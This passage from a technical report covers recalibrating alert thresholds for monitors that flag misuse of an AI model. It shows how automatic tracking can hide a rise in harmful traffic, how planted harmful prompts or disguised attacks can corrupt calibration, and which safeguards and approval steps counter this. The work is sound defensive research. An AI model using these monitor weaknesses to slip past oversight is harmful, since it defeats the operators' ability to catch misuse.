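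Performance can be much better than this worst case. El Halabi and Brandt's simulations suggest comparing the label delay with how long patterns in the data last, although the ratio of the two predicted performance well for only one of the three kinds of pattern they tried. A two-day wait for labels probably does little harm if benign scores drift over months, but it makes the method useless against an attack that lasts an afternoon.

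Several other papers from 2026 relax the assumption further. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* proves a long-run result for delays up to a known maximum. *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* covers labels that arrive only when the system requests them, which is closer to how review teams work, and handles delays by running several copies of the method in turn. *Capacity-Constrained Delayed Feedback for Online Conformal Risk Control* points out that earlier methods with delayed labels assume the system can keep track of every pending case, and it studies what happens when the system can't.

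A team could also try to control the miss rate directly. *Taming False Positives in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Human Feedback* (Vishwakarma, Lin and Vinayak, 2024) describes a system in which experts label every flagged item and a random share of the rest. (The paper's "false positive" is an outlier that passes as normal, which is a miss in this report.) Experts check everything at first, and the system lets items pass only once it can show with high confidence that the miss rate is below a limit.

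This is impractical when harm is rare. For a 5% limit on misses, 95% confidence and 1,000 candidate thresholds, the paper's formula requires at least 18,000 known harmful cases. The invented service has 100 harmful cases a day, so people would have to read all its traffic for six months before the monitor could clear any exchange. The guarantee also holds only if the data don't drift, though the method can use a moving window to recover faster after a change. A follow-up, *ASAT* (2025), updates the scores as well as the threshold. It assumes the experts' labels are correct and doesn't restart the method after detecting a shift, which it leaves to future work.

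### How tracking can conceal a rise in misuse

The main objection to automatic adjustment is that, without labels, it controls the alert rate. When misuse rises, the alert rate rises too, and the tracker raises the threshold until the number of alerts is back to normal.

Suppose harmful exchanges on the invented service increase from 100 to 1,000 a day, while benign traffic stays the same. The figures below use the same bell-curve assumption as before.

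| | Threshold (log-odds) | Alerts per day | Real | False | Missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rise | 3.29 | 580 | 80 | 500 | 20 | 14% |
| After, fixed threshold | 3.29 | 1,300 | 800 | 500 | 200 | 62% |
| After, tracker holds alerts at 580 | 4.01 | 580 | 550 | 30 | 450 | 95% |

With η = 0.01, the tracker would get close to the new threshold within a day. A chart of daily alerts would then look normal, although the monitor would be missing 450 harmful exchanges a day, more than twice as many as with a fixed threshold. The main sign of the problem would be a jump in precision.

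The tracker also moves the threshold in the wrong direction. With misuse ten times as common, the cost rule would lower it by about 0.56.

Shire and Kim measured this effect. After a model update, they reset a probe's threshold so that it kept its rank among the scores of unlabelled traffic, 1% of which was harmful before the update. This worked when the share of harmful prompts stayed the same, and the average false positive rate was 0.98–1.09 times the target. When the share rose to 5%, the probe caught only 20–32% of harmful prompts, depending on the test, compared with 35–72% using thresholds set on benign prompts alone. When the share rose to 25%, the rank-based threshold caught 4–7%.

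### Safeguards and how they fail

The most direct safeguard is to adjust the threshold using only false alarms that reviewers have confirmed. After the tenfold rise, a team that can read 600 alerts a day would read a random 600 of the day's 1,300 alerts and find about 230 false alarms. Scaling up gives an estimate of 500 false alarms a day, with a standard error of about 20. This is the same as before the rise, so the team would leave the threshold unchanged.

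This depends on the reviewers' judgement. If half of the real alerts are attacks disguised well enough to fool the reviewers, they will count about 900 false alarms, and the threshold will rise after all. Harmful prompts can also contaminate a saved set of benign exchanges. When Shire and Kim replaced ten of 1,000 stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones, thresholds set for a 1% FPR caught less than 2% of harmful prompts. The ten harmful prompts took up the whole top 1%, so the threshold was higher than every benign prompt's score.

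An operator who removes every alert from the calibration set to avoid contamination creates the opposite bias, which grows with each recalibration. Suppose the operator does this monthly, with a target FPR of 0.05%. The first recalibration excludes the top 0.05% of benign scores and then sets the threshold to flag the top 0.05% of the rest, so the new FPR is 0.1%. The next excludes that 0.1%, and the FPR becomes 0.15%. After a year it is 0.65%, or about 6,500 false alarms a day. The operator therefore has to put confirmed false alarms back into the set. If reviewers read only 600 of 1,300 alerts, each false alarm they confirm should count as about 2.2.

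A fixed upper limit on the threshold works even if nobody reviews anything. With a limit of 3.5 in the tenfold case, the service would have about 970 alerts a day and miss 260 harmful exchanges instead of 450. But when benign scores really have risen, the limit can produce more false alarms than the team can read. If they all rise by 0.5, a threshold of 3.5 produces about 1,350 false alarms a day, and the team can read 600. The operator then has to decide whether to raise the limit, which is better than letting software decide. The operator also has to set a new limit when the scorer is replaced.

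A weekly cap on how far the threshold can move gives people time to respond. At 0.05 per week, the tracker would take about 14 weeks to raise the threshold from 3.29 to 4.01. But if misuse keeps growing, or an attacker keeps sending high-scoring exchanges, the threshold can still rise by 2.6 in a year, which would cut the TPR to about 4%. The operator should therefore also limit the total change since a person last approved the threshold.

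In a capped update, the smoothing rate and the cap can each make the other redundant. In *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, the threshold moves each month by 5% of the distance to a newly computed value, and the change can't exceed 5% of the old threshold. The cap therefore limits an increase only if the new value is more than double the old one. Smoothing alone is very slow, taking 14 months to close half the gap after a lasting change. A percentage cap also makes no sense for log-odds, which can be zero or negative.

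Reviewing a random sample of exchanges below the threshold can reveal a rise in harmful exchanges that the alert count doesn't show. Once the tracker has settled at 4.01, about 10,400 exchanges a day score between the old loose threshold and the new one, and about 420 of them are harmful. A random sample of 100 from this range would include about four harmful exchanges. Before the rise, a random 100 scoring between the two original thresholds would usually have included none. This check is sensitive and takes little reviewing, but it fails if the new attacks score like ordinary traffic.

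A reasonable combination is to let software make small changes to the threshold based on confirmed false alarms, within a cap and a fixed limit, while reviewers keep sampling items that score below it. A tracker that uses all alerts but no labels is safer for deciding what people read first than for deciding what to block.

### Reweighting old scores to match new traffic

After a change in the traffic mix, collecting new benign scores takes time. In 2019, Tibshirani and colleagues showed how to keep using the old ones by giving more weight to those that resemble the new traffic. The weight of an old exchange is

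w = (how common such exchanges are now) / (how common they were before)

and the conformal p-value of a new exchange becomes

p = (w_new + total weight of old scores at least as high) / (w_new + total weight of all old scores)

If all the weights are 1, this is the ordinary conformal p-value.

Suppose very long prompts grow from 1% to 5% of benign traffic. Each old long prompt gets a weight of 5, and every other prompt gets 0.95/0.99, or about 0.96. Of 10,000 old benign scores, about one long prompt and four others exceed the threshold. Their total weight is 5 + 3.8 = 8.8 out of 10,000, which gives the correct new FPR of 0.088%. But more than half of that estimate comes from a single prompt, and reweighting can't add tail data that the old set lacks.

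According to Gibbs and Candès, the method requires that the relationship between inputs and outcomes stay the same, so that only the mix of inputs changes, and that the weights be known or estimated very accurately. The old data must also include examples of every kind of exchange in the new traffic, because weighting cannot make up for a missing kind.

When the mix changes in ways the operator can't list, the weights are usually estimated by training a classifier to tell old exchanges from new ones and converting its probabilities into ratios. Without labels on the new traffic, this method brings back the problem of concealed misuse. In the tenfold case, exchanges above the strict threshold become 2.2 times as common. A classifier that picked this up would give benign look-alikes a weight of about 2.2, which would make the FPR appear to be 0.11% and lead the operator to raise the threshold.

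Leong tested reweighting on the same four safety classifiers as in the drift experiments. For each prompt, the method had to produce a set of labels that contained the true one 90% of the time. After a shift, Leong trained a logistic regression on the classifiers' embeddings to separate 300 old prompts from the new ones, and limited the weights to between 0.1 and 10.

For three of the four classifiers, the regression separated old and new prompts perfectly, so it gave every old prompt the minimum weight of 0.1. Equal weights have the same effect as no weights, so the correction did almost nothing, and no error message appeared. For the fourth classifier, one of the small fine-tuned models, reweighting raised the share of sets containing the true label from 39.5% to 78.5% on paraphrased harmful prompts, but by only two percentage points on prompts with optimised suffixes.

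Embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so a regression trained on only a few hundred prompts can perfectly separate two groups even when nothing has changed. Leong confirmed this for one of the three failed classifiers by randomly splitting old prompts into two groups. The regression separated the groups with 94% accuracy on its training data but did no better than chance on other prompts.

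On a collection of public jailbreaks, compressing the embeddings to 32 dimensions raised the share of sets that contained the true label from 55.5% to 88.5% for Llama Guard and from 69% to 89.5% for ShieldGemma. ShieldGemma's weights collapsed again with 64 dimensions, and both classifiers' weights collapsed with 128. Leong didn't measure this improvement on the other kinds of shift.

The experiment also violated one of the method's conditions, because all the old prompts were benign and all the new ones were harmful. The recovery may therefore not carry over to ordinary changes in benign traffic. A result at a 90% target is also little evidence about the top 0.05% of scores. An operator reweighting the data should start with a few known groups, such as languages or prompt lengths, whose shares are easy to count. If the weights come from a classifier, the operator should check how many are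 at the upper or lower limit, and whether the classifier can distinguish old prompts from new ones when it wasn't trained on them.

### Approving, logging and reversing a change

Whoever proposes a new threshold should state the cause of the drift and the evidence for it, and a second person should approve the change. The proposal should include the expected FPR with its upper confidence limit, the expected number of alerts, and the TPR for each category of known attack under the old and new thresholds.

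Reviewers can also read the exchanges that would no longer trigger alerts under a higher threshold. If the invented service raised its threshold from 3.29 to 3.5, about 275 exchanges a day would stop triggering alerts, about six of them harmful. Ten reviewers could read a day's worth in half a day, so the person who approves the change can see which harmful exchanges it would miss.

Software can automatically make small changes to the threshold within the approved limits. A larger increase should wait for approval, because its harm is hard to see afterwards. If the monitor sends alerts to a review queue, a decrease can take effect immediately during an attack, since any mistake will show up as extra alerts. If the monitor blocks replies, a decrease also needs approval, because it affects users who have done nothing wrong.

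The log should record the following for each change:

- the old and new thresholds, the time of the switch, and who approved it
- the versions of the scorer, its prompt and the watched model
- the dates and sources of the calibration scores, and every exchange that the operator removed, with the reason
- the target, the method and the expected number of alerts
- the conditions for reversing the change

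The dates also matter for later recalibration, because the operator can weight a reviewed exchange correctly only if they know which threshold applied at the time and how likely reviewers were to read that exchange.

The operator should decide before the switch what results would justify reversing it, because people may defend the new threshold once it is in use. At a threshold of 3.5, the operator can expect about 306 alerts a day, with a standard deviation of at least 17. The operator should investigate if the daily count goes above 400 or below 200, and should restore the old threshold immediately if the TPR on planted attacks clearly drops. For the first two weeks, the system should keep recording which exchanges the old threshold would have flagged, and reviewers should read a sample of those the new threshold doesn't flag.

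After the scorer or model changes, the operator has to restore the old version together with its threshold. If the old version is no longer available, which can happen with an outside provider, the operator needs a fallback, such as a threshold computed in advance for a second monitor.
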